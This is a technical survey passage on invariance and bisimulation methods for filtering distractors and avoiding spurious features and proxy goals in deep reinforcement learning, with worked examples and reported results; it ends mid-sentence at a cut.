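# Invariance and bisimulation representations for generalization in deep reinforcement learning

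## Representations, distractions and proxy goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, so the agent can work from rich input such as camera images instead of a short list of measurements. Most of what an image contains is irrelevant to the task, but agents often come to depend on some of it, so they score well in training and fail when the scenery changes. To prevent this, invariance and bisimulation methods try to remove irrelevant detail from the agent's internal representation of its input before that representation reaches the part of the network that picks actions.

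A simulated robot might have to cross a floor and touch a ball while a camera films it from the side. A screen on the wall behind the robot plays a video that fills most of the image but is irrelevant to the task.

### Decision processes and encoders

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it with five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. For the robot, the state consists of its joint angles and speeds, its position and the ball's position.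 An action is a setting of the motors. The reward is 1 for touching the ball and 0 otherwise.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a touch ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

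The robot's network receives only an image x, not the state. An encoder φ turns the image into a vector φ(x). In the common actor-critic design, the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates value, are separate networks that both take this vector as input. The encoder used in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to 50 numbers and is trained only on the critic's errors. An encoder trained this way keeps whatever helps the critic predict return during training, and a feature that merely accompanies reward can help as much as one that causes it.

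### Block MDPs and exogenous noise

Defining what a good encoder should keep requires a model of how images are generated. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the block MDP, in which a small number of hidden, or latent, states produces a possibly infinite number of observations. In latent state z, the environment emits observation x with probability q(x | z). The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one latent state. Observations therefore fall into non-overlapping blocks, one per latent state, and a perfect decoder exists that maps every image to the state that produced it. An agent with that decoder could solve a small MDP over latent states instead of one over images. The number of samples the paper's algorithm needs grows with the number of latent states but doesn't depend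 explicitly on the number of possible images.

The assumption that each observation identifies a single latent state is a strong one. One frame of a robot in mid-stride does not show how fast the leg is moving, so two different latent states can share an image. The usual fix is to give the agent the last few frames together, but this does not help much when an object is hidden, such as a ball behind a pillar.

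A block MDP also leaves the video inside the latent state. If the robot has 1,000 possible configurations and the video 1,000 frames, there are a million latent states, and nothing in the model marks the frames as useless. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, added the missing structure with the exogenous block MDP. It splits the latent state into a task part s and a noise part ξ (the Greek letter xi), which start out independent and then evolve separately:

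P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

Actions appear only in the first factor. The noise evolves independently and does not affect reward. In Efroni and colleagues' example of an agent walking past a pond, the agent's position on the path belongs to the task part, while the ducks, ripples and changing sunlight are exogenous noise. The noise can be as simple as a frame number. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) model a robot's background video as a number that increases by one at every step and returns to zero at the end of the clip. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of robot control with visual distractors, similarly separates joint positions, velocities and the goal location from camera viewpoint, background and the robot's colour.

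Unlike camera grain, this noise has an order in time, and some learning methods encode that order. Efroni and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to tell real transitions from fake ones. The model can do this using the ducks' positions, so the method learns a separate abstract state for each combination of walker and ducks. The ideal encoder would return s and drop ξ, reducing the robot's problem from a million states to a thousand.

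Some things fit the split awkwardly. Suppose a lamp in the room switches the reward on and off by itself. The lamp has to go into the task part because it affects the reward, even though the robot cannot control it.

### Distractors, spurious features and proxy objectives

If the screen shows a random clip in every episode, the video is a distractor, meaning visible variation that is irrelevant to the task. The agent needs extra experience to learn to ignore it, and an unfamiliar clip can still disrupt the encoder later.

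A spurious feature predicts reward or good actions in training without causing reward. The same video becomes a spurious feature if it always starts at its first frame, because each frame then shows how much time has passed in the episode. For example, frame 300 appears when the robot has nearly reached the ball. The video still satisfies the equation above, so a feature can be both exogenous noise and spurious. Stone and colleagues draw a random clip and a random starting frame for each episode, which removes the correlation between the frame and the robot's progress.

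Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case of this in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward grows as the character moves to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer, clouds and textures that scroll by as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, but far from solving the problem. Song and colleagues also use a linear control problem to show why training doesn't determine which features a policy uses. The observation contains the state twice, once in a form common to all levels and once in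 a form specific to one level. A policy trained only on that level can use either copy, or any blend of the two, and perform exactly as well.

An agent can learn to respond to a spurious cue with little effect on its score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on a mixture of factual questions, which call for web search, and mathematics problems, which do not. Every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index reference. When the researchers added the tag to school-level mathematics problems, the share of problems on which the agent searched the web rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%.

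A proxy objective is a goal that earned the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose a robot is trained to touch a ball that always lies at the right-hand end of the floor. "Touch the ball" and "walk to the right-hand end" then earn identical reward. If someone moves the ball to the left and the robot still walks to the right-hand end, it has pursued the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, such as falling over. It defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when test reward is low and the agent's movements fit the pursuit of some reward function better than they fit a policy that pursues none. The reward function may remain unclear, since "go right" and "go to the wall" can predict the same path.

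Spurious features concern the information a policy uses, while proxy objectives concern what its behaviour brings about. Relying on a spurious feature can lead a policy to pursue a proxy objective. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, without reward, so this failure is related to goal misgeneralization but is not an instance of it. It still shows why success rate alone is a poor measure here, since it does not distinguish carrying out the wrong task from other failures. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow instructions, recombines cues and tasks in the same way and separately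 counts the episodes in which the robot attempts the task the cue suggests.

An encoder that removes the video perfectly still keeps the robot's own position, because position responds to actions and is relevant to reward. The policy "walk to the right-hand end" uses only variables that this encoder keeps, so removing distractors doesn't rule out this proxy goal. The training data also provide different evidence in the two cases. Random videos change while the reward stays the same, which is evidence that the video doesn't matter, but if the ball never moves, no episode contains evidence that the right-hand end is the wrong goal. The encoder may even make the problem worse by discarding the ball, since with a fixed ball the robot's position alone predicts reward, and some encoders discard everything unnecessary for that prediction.

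A few training episodes that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal may not be enough to determine which one the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses at most 0.01 of the true return on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce such a policy. The paper's theorem establishes only that the policy exists, and which policy training finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

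### Two kinds of test

Most work on distractors uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with plain backgrounds. In the original suite, every change in the image comes from a change in the task state, so agents have nothing to filter out. Stone and colleagues added video backgrounds, random object colours and a moving camera without changing the physics or the tasks. Of the agents trained on plain backgrounds, the best lost half their score when a video made up less than a tenth of the blended background. The difficulty depends heavily on the video, however. Luo and colleagues found that the greyscale clips common in this literature are not much harder than a plain background, even for ordinary agents, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method can filter out distractions.

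*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduces Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program generates each level's layout, artwork and object placement. The agent trains on a limited set of levels, usually 500, or 200 at the easier setting, and then faces levels from the full range. Cobbe and colleagues consider video backgrounds a superficial remedy because the agent still meets nearly identical states. In Procgen, the task-relevant part of the state changes too, so an agent whose encoder ignores the scenery must still solve layouts it has never seen.

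*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each level by a context, meaning the random seed or list of settings that determines it. An in-distribution test draws new contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts, as standard Procgen does, while an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different one. Luo and colleagues count unseen video clips as out-of-distribution, but when the training and test clips come from one collection, the test could equally be called in-distribution.

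If a level generator always puts the ball on the right, an agent that has learned to go right instead of seeking the ball will pass every unseen level from that generator. To detect such a proxy objective, a test has to separate the proxy from the intended goal, which always coincided in training. Kirk and colleagues point out that this is hard in purely generated environments, because the researcher chooses only a seed and cannot change one factor while holding the others fixed. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the Procgen games to separate the two.

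### Four views of what to keep

Researchers disagree about what an encoder should keep and about how much special training it needs.

- On the first view, the agent should train in several environments and keep the features whose relation to reward and its future is the same in all of them. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, argue that under suitable assumptions these are the causal ancestors of reward, the variables that affect it now or later, directly or through other variables.
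- The second view rests on bisimulation, which groups states that have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group, whatever the action. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a dishwashing robot that can ignore the kitchen wallpaper.
- The third view keeps only what the agent's actions can affect. Its main tool is a multistep inverse model, which predicts the action taken now from the present observation and a later one. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) develops this approach.
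- The fourth view holds that ordinary training does as well with simple additions, such as randomly cropped images or an extra loss for predicting the encoder's own next output.

The second and third views differ even in the robot's room. Bisimulation keeps the lamp that switches the reward on and off, whereas predicting the robot's actions may not require it. Predicting actions may, however, require information about a loose pebble that the robot can kick, which bisimulation discards because the pebble has no effect on reward.

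The dispute with the fourth view is empirical. Methods of the first three kinds usually combine several losses and design changes, so it is hard to tell from a better score whether the special loss produced it. An encoder that handles new videos also may not help in newly generated levels, where the task part changes too. And an agent whose encoder filters out the video perfectly can still learn to "walk to the right-hand end", so testing whether such encoders lead agents to adopt fewer proxy objectives requires a separate experiment.

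## First view: what stays the same across environments is causal

Suppose the robot trains in two rooms, and the clip on the screen starts at its first frame in both but plays at double speed in the second. Frame 300 then appears when the robot has almost reached the ball in the first room, but only halfway there in the second. The frame helps to predict reward in both rooms, but by a different rule in each, whereas the same rule links the robot's distance from the ball to reward in both. An algorithm with access to the room labels can detect this difference, but without them it can only find that the frame helps to predict reward.

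Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the same argument about photographs. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength differs between them, which is a reason to distrust it. Researchers routinely shuffle their data before training, which destroys the evidence of this variation.

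Comparing training environments, instead of just averaging over them, is attractive in reinforcement learning because an agent might then need very few of them to generalize. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary agents can need many thousands, while their own experiments use two or three. Their 2020 paper is the starting point for this line of work in reinforcement learning, so its experiments are small.

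### Testing every set of variables

The main tool comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method takes a target Y, a list of candidate predictors X, and data from several environments. It assumes that some set S* of the predictors determines Y, apart from noise, in the same way everywhere:

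Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ in S*, εᵉ)

Here e labels the environment. The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in all environments, and the noise is independent of the predictors in S*. Everything else about the predictors may change. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no environment interferes with Y itself, because changing the value of a cause does not change how Y responds to it. The user doesn't need to know which variables each environment altered.

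The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, fit a regression of Y on that subset and test whether the same relationship holds in every environment. One version of the test checks whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in each.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return only the variables that appear in all the subsets that remain.

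The last step may look wasteful, but it is what makes the guarantee possible. Several subsets can pass, some only because the environments are too similar to expose them. If each test wrongly rejects a true relationship with probability at most α, the set S* survives with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it survives, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Writing Ŝ for the answer,

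P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 0.05, the chance of selecting any false cause is at most 5%. The method may still miss true causes, because the guarantee doesn't cover them. With a single environment, nothing varies, so the empty set passes the test and the method returns no causes.

An example from gene-knockout experiments shows how the method selects a variable. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experimental data than in the observational data, so the empty set failed the test. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passed. The method selects YPL273W unless some set without it also passes, in which case it selects nothing.

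Finding all the direct causes requires more varied data. For linear relationships with Gaussian noise, it is enough to have, for each variable other than Y, an environment that intervenes on that variable alone and sets it to a value other than its usual average. Sometimes a single well-placed intervention on one cause is enough. Intervening on an effect of Y only helps to rule out that variable as a cause.

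The drawback is the number of subsets. Twenty variables have about a million, and an image has thousands of pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest screening out most variables beforehand. Statisticians are still working on the search. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) studies how much computation it inherently requires, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) applies optimization methods for problems that mix yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities.

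### Why the ancestors of reward matter

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the natural first target, but its direct causes are not enough to predict return. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart back and forth to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. An upright pole earns the same reward now whether it is motionless or falling fast, but the rewards that follow differ. Predicting return therefore also requires the velocities of the cart and the pole, which an encoder that kept only the direct causes of reward would discard.

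Zhang and colleagues handle this by keeping every causal ancestor of the reward. They consider a family of block MDPs that share latent states, dynamics and rewards but produce different observations. Besides the block assumption, they need two assumptions about causes. First, variables at one time step can affect only the present reward and the variables at the next step, so the components of the next observation are independent given the present one. Second, each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable that either fixes the variable's value or changes how it is generated.

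Their theorem states that an encoder that outputs only the ancestors of reward is a valid state abstraction in every environment of the family, meaning that observations that agree on those variables are equivalent under bisimulation. This holds because the reward depends only on these ancestors, and every cause of an ancestor is also an ancestor. The ancestors' current values therefore determine the probabilities of their next values, regardless of the other variables.

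### The linear algorithm on three variables

If someone supplies the variables and all the relationships are linear, repeated use of invariant causal prediction can find the ancestors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in the workshop version of their paper with three variables, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

x₁′ = x₁ + ε₁
x₂′ = x₁ + ε₂
x₃′ = x₃ + ε₃

Take the reward to depend on x₂ alone, as in the causal diagram that accompanies the theorem. The algorithm then works backwards from the reward:

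1. With the reward as target, invariant causal prediction returns x₂.
2. With the next value of x₂ as target, it returns x₁.
3. With the next value of x₁ as target, it returns x₁ again. No new targets remain, so the answer is {x₁, x₂}.

Read literally, the published pseudocode would stop after the first step, because it skips any variable already in the answer. It should instead skip variables that have already served as targets. The equations also differ in the final paper, where x₂ depends on its own past and x₃ depends on x₂. The answer is still {x₁, x₂}, but with these equations x₁ belongs in it only if the reward depends directly on x₁.

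Each search adds a risk of a false discovery, so the algorithm divides the overall risk level α by the number of variables. With three variables and an α of 5%, each search uses a level of about 1.7%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on data from three environments with altered noise. They fitted one linear predictor to {x₁, x₂} and another to all three variables, and tested both in new environments that set x₃ to unusual values. The predictor without x₃ had no generalization error, while the other could be wrong by any amount. For example, if it gives x₃ a weight of 0.01 and a test environment sets x₃ to 1,000, x₃ adds 10 to the prediction.

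This example also shows a tension in the theory. The abstraction is valid across environments only if the interventions don't change the ancestors of reward, as the paper's appendix states, but the search needs something upstream of its target to vary. If two rooms differ only in wallpaper and the robot behaves identically in both, the reward has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the algorithm returns no variables. The three-variable experiment avoids this by also altering the noise on x₁ and x₂, which strictly breaks the theorem's condition. This matters little if only the spread of the noise changes, since the best prediction of the next state stays the same. Different starting positions in each room could also supply the variation without changing the dynamics.

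The method also gives no way to judge a variable that stays constant throughout training. Zhang and colleagues show that an encoder that keeps such a variable can be valid in every training environment but fail when the variable changes. A ball that always lies at the right-hand end causes a related problem, because "touch the ball" and "walk to the right-hand end" are then equally invariant.

### Training an encoder on images

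With images nobody supplies the list of variables, so Zhang and colleagues' second method trains a neural network to separate what the environments share from what is specific to each. It has these parts:

- A shared encoder φ, whose output should contain only what matters for the task, and a separate encoder ψₑ for each environment, which can hold the rest, such as the background colour.
- A shared dynamics model f that predicts the next output of φ from the present one and the action, and an environment-specific model fₑ that does the same for ψₑ.
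- A decoder D that combines the two predictions into a prediction of the next image x′, and a reward model R that uses only the output of φ.
- A classifier C that predicts from the output of φ which environment an image came from.

Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

dynamics loss = Σₑ E[(D(f(φ(x), a), fₑ(ψₑ(x), a)) − x′)²]

reward loss = Σₑ E[(R(φ(x), a, φ(x′)) − r)²]

total = dynamics loss + α_R · reward loss − α_C · H(C(φ(x)))

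The weights α_R and α_C set the balance between the terms. Without the last term, φ could encode everything, including the background. H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. Training alternates between improving the classifier's ability to identify the environment and changing φ so that the classifier fails. With two environments, the encoder has succeeded when the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy.

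Invariant causal prediction compares the relationship between features and target across environments, whereas the classifier compares the distribution of the features themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) draws the same distinction between invariant predictors and invariant representations, and favours invariant predictors because matching distributions can easily fail in new environments. It can fail because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the distribution of a true cause can itself differ between environments. If the robot usually starts near the ball in the red room and far from it in the blue one, the classifier can identify the room from the robot's distance to the ball, so the classifier term pushes the encoder to discard that distance. Different starting positions can therefore hurt this algorithm, though they would help the linear one.

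Zhang and colleagues also bound how far an imperfect encoder can distort values. Let r_max be the largest error of the reward model, d_max the largest error of the dynamics model, and K a limit on how sharply value can change with the encoder's output. Then the true value Q and the value Q̄ computed in the learned model satisfy

|Q(x, a) − Q̄(φ(x), a)| ≤ (r_max + γ · K · d_max) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the denominator multiplies errors by 100, so a reward error of 0.01 alone allows values to be off by 1. Encouragingly, reducing the model errors is a regression problem, so it depends on the total number of samples rather than the number of environments. But the errors in the bound are worst cases over all observations, including those from new environments, so they can't be measured from training data. A second bound, on the dynamics model's error in a new environment, grows with the distance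 between the encoded states there and those seen in training. Zhang and colleagues concede that the conditions for this second bound are hard to guarantee in practice.

### One best predictor for all environments

Invariant risk minimization avoids both the search over subsets and the matching of feature distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate it with a small example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

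X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. A regression on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Pooled training would rely mostly on X₂, since it is the better predictor, and would fail badly in an environment where X₂ was set to an arbitrary value. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the noise in Y changes. Matching the distribution of features fails because X₁ varies more in the second environment.

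Arjovsky and colleagues ask only that the best predictor on top of the encoder be the same everywhere. If Lᵉ is the average prediction loss in environment e and w is a predictor that acts on the output of φ, the objective is

minimize over φ and w: Σₑ Lᵉ(w∘φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, no other predictor w̄ gives a lower loss Lᵉ(w̄∘φ) than w does.

Checking the condition requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment every time φ changes. The practical version replaces it with a penalty. The network φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

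minimize over φ: Σₑ [ Lᵉ(φ) + λ · (dLᵉ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The penalty applies in any environment where scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss, because the derivative there is not zero. The setting λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. In the example, with squared error as the loss, predicting Y with X₁ makes the derivative zero in both environments. When the prediction is c·X₂, the only nonzero c that makes the derivative zero is 20/21 in the first environment and 40/41 in the second, so no nonzero c avoids the penalty in both.

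The best-known demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while training with the invariance penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test, so the penalty removed most of the dependence on colour with just two training environments.

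Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for invariant risk minimization covers only linear encoders and may require many environments. Later papers, including *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), identified cases in which the method fails.

### Experiments with two training environments

Zhang and colleagues tested their neural-network method on three problems, with ten runs per method. For each problem, they trained the agent or model in two environments and then tested it in new ones.

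The first problem used Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, with a random background colour in each environment. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on two colours and tested them on two others, measuring the models' prediction error, not the robot's reward. The full method had a lower test error than both the same method trained in one environment and a single model trained on the pooled data. The invariant-risk baseline started with a much higher error that fell slowly, and they found it "very brittle to tune in practice". Better settings might have helped, so its poor result is weak evidence against the principle. The pooled baseline lacks both the classifier and the separate encoders, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the classifier.

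The second problem was imitation. Zhang and colleagues trained an expert on Cheetah Run's joint positions and speeds, recorded its behaviour from two camera angles, and trained networks to predict its actions from the images. They then measured the prediction error from a third angle. The error grew during training for every method, including theirs, but much more slowly for theirs. Their method therefore slowed overfitting, but its encoder had not learned to ignore the camera angle. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), Bica and colleagues took a similar approach to imitation across environments in 2021.

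Only the third problem involved training a policy by reinforcement learning. The agent had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and it received the state as a list of numbers rather than as images. Zhang and colleagues added a spurious copy of the last number in the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. They also added a number that identified the environment. A little random noise on the original but not on the copy made the agent more likely to rely on the copy.

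Two baselines used the same underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control. One trained on the pooled data, and the other added the invariant-risk penalty to the critic's loss. Zhang and colleagues' method had a much smaller gap between training and test reward than either. Pooled training failed even without the noise, so the agent used the copy even when the copy had no particular advantage. This result is the clearest of the three because it measures the policy's reward and the spurious feature is known exactly. It is also a very easy case for an encoder, which has to discard only a couple of numbers rather than a video. Penalties on the critic remained in use. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that constrain the critic's errors to be consistent across environments and keep the features that allow this.

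### Invariant policies

An agent needs good actions, and a full model of the dynamics may be more than it needs to find them. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, therefore apply the invariant-risk condition to the policy directly. If Gᵉ is the expected return in environment e, their objective is

maximize over φ and π: Σₑ Gᵉ(π∘φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, no other policy π̄ gives a higher return Gᵉ(π̄∘φ) than π does.

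The environments may differ in any way that leaves the best actions unchanged. The algorithm uses a game adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) instead of a gradient penalty. Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The algorithm updates the policies in turn, changing each one to increase the average policy's return in its environment while the others stay fixed. At an equilibrium, changing any one policy alone cannot increase the average policy's return in the corresponding environment. Under mild technical conditions, these equilibria correspond to the invariant policies.

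Sonar and colleagues first tried Song and colleagues' linear control problem, in which the state has 20 dimensions and its environment-specific copy has 1,000. The table shows the average cost in new environments. Lower is better, and a controller given the true state scores 32.1.

| Training environments | Ordinary gradient descent | Two-layer linear policy | Invariant policy, no learned encoder | Invariant policy, learned encoder |
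|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 45.3 |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, but with two environments even the best cost is more than twice the ideal. A learned encoder helps with two environments but makes little difference with more. Sonar and colleagues left the encoder out of their other two experiments, so any invariance those agents learned is in the policy and not in a separate representation.

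In the second experiment, an agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trained on the pooled environments. Both methods averaged a reward of 0.94 on the training colours. On grey keys, the invariant policy averaged 0.85 and PPO 0.80. The standard deviation between runs was 0.03 for the invariant policy and 0.12 for PPO, so the gain in consistency is clearer than the gain in average reward. The observations represent colours as integers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the experiment is closer to a test of an unfamiliar number than of an unfamiliar appearance.

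The third experiment changed the physics instead of the appearance, which violates Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the environments share dynamics. A simulated robot with a hook for a hand learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, and was then tested at friction between 1.1 and 1.5. At 1.1, the invariant policy opened 99.0% of the doors and PPO opened 96.6%. At 1.5, they opened 81.0% and 78.2%, with standard deviations above 12 points over five runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

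The robots' techniques differed more than their scores. All five invariant policies hooked the handle, while PPO did so consistently in only one of its five runs. In three runs it used the outside of the hook, which works on loose hinges but less reliably on stiff ones, and in the other it mixed the two. Both techniques can open the training doors, so the requirement that a policy be optimal in every training environment does not obviously explain why the game produced policies that hook the handle.

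## Second view: states with the same rewards and futures should be treated alike

Bisimulation groups states by their present and future rewards, so it can discover that wallpaper is irrelevant from a single room, whereas invariance methods do so by comparing rooms. Computer scientists first used the idea to decide when two running processes behave identically. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) took a related algorithm, which shrinks simple abstract machines called automata, and adapted it to MDPs. Their version merges an MDP's states into groups, which become the states of a smaller MDP whose solution also solves the original.

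### The bisimulation relation

Givan, Dean and Greig gave the standard definition in 2003. A division of the states into groups is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every group G.

Here P(G | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in G. Several divisions may qualify. For instance, giving each state its own group always works but simplifies nothing. The useful division is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as the conditions allow.

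In a small example, there are three situations and a single action. A gives reward 0 and leads to B, B gives reward 1 and stays at B, and C gives reward 0 and stays at C. Each situation appears against red or blue wallpaper, which never changes, so there are six states. We can find the coarsest division by starting with all six in one group and splitting only where the conditions require. The two B states split off first because their reward is different. The A states then split from the C states because A leads to the B group and C does not. The red and blue versions of each situation have the same reward and lead to the same group, so the procedure stops with three groups. It has discarded the wallpaper using only rewards and transitions.

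The relation is too strict for practical use. Suppose two more states give no reward. One leads to B with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50, and both otherwise lead to C. These states are almost interchangeable, but the relation separates them just as it separates B from C. An agent that estimates probabilities from experience will almost never find two that match exactly, so it would merge very few states.

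### From a relation to a distance

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In 2011 they extended it to continuous states. With a weight c between 0 and 1, the bisimulation metric is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d) ].

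The first term is the gap in immediate reward. The second, W, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. The maximum is over actions, so the distance reflects the action for which the two states differ most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the distances. A distance of zero means that the two states are bisimilar.

Ferns and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance W as a transport problem. One distribution is the supply of probability at each state, and the other is the demand. Each move from one state to another counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states, and W is the smallest total that meets the demand. For the two nearly identical states, the best plan moves 0.01 of probability from B to C. The distance between B and C is 1, so with c at 0.9 the two states are only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 apart.

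A simpler measure, total variation, compares the probabilities state by state and ignores how similar the states are. It treats a move to B on red and a move to B on blue as completely different outcomes. Even comparing probabilities group by group can be crude. When Ferns and colleagues used this method to merge nearby states in a 5-by-5 grid with a high discount factor, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as they raised the tolerance. The Wasserstein version merged states gradually, but took 100 to 10,000 times longer to compute.

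The definition has d on both sides, so d is usually computed by iteration. The method starts with every distance at zero, computes the right-hand side for every pair of states, and repeats with the new distances. This converges because each update brings any two guesses at d closer together. If two guesses differ by at most 0.5 on any pair, their transport terms also differ by at most 0.5, because each transport plan moves one unit of probability in total. The reward terms are the same for both guesses, so multiplying the transport terms by c = 0.9 leaves a difference of at most 0.45. Each further update reduces this bound by the same factor, so every starting guess leads to the same solution.

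After n updates starting from zero, the error is at most cⁿ. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 updates when c is 0.9 and 459 when c is 0.99. The computation for each update grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. For the robot and its video, with a million latent states, the fourth power is 10²⁴.

### Distances and values in the wallpaper example

With c and the discount factor γ both at 0.9, the distances between situations are

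d(B, C) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(B, C), so d(B, C) = 1

d(A, C) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × d(B, C) = 0.9

d(A, B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(B, B) = 0.1.

B on red and B on blue give the same reward and each leads back to itself, so their distance x satisfies x = 0.9x, which means x = 0. The same holds for C. A on red and A on blue lead to the two B states, so their distance is also zero.

The result would be the same if the wallpaper changed at random. The transport plan could pair each possible next state with one that shows the same situation, whatever the colours, and the distance between the paired states would be zero. Luo and colleagues use this pairing to prove that in any exogenous block MDP, the distance under the metric between observations that differ only in noise is zero. An encoder could represent each of the six states with a single number: 0 for C, 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

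These numbers are also the states' values divided by 10. B earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A earns the same one step later and is worth 9, and C is worth 0. Ferns and colleagues prove that whenever c is at least γ, optimal values satisfy

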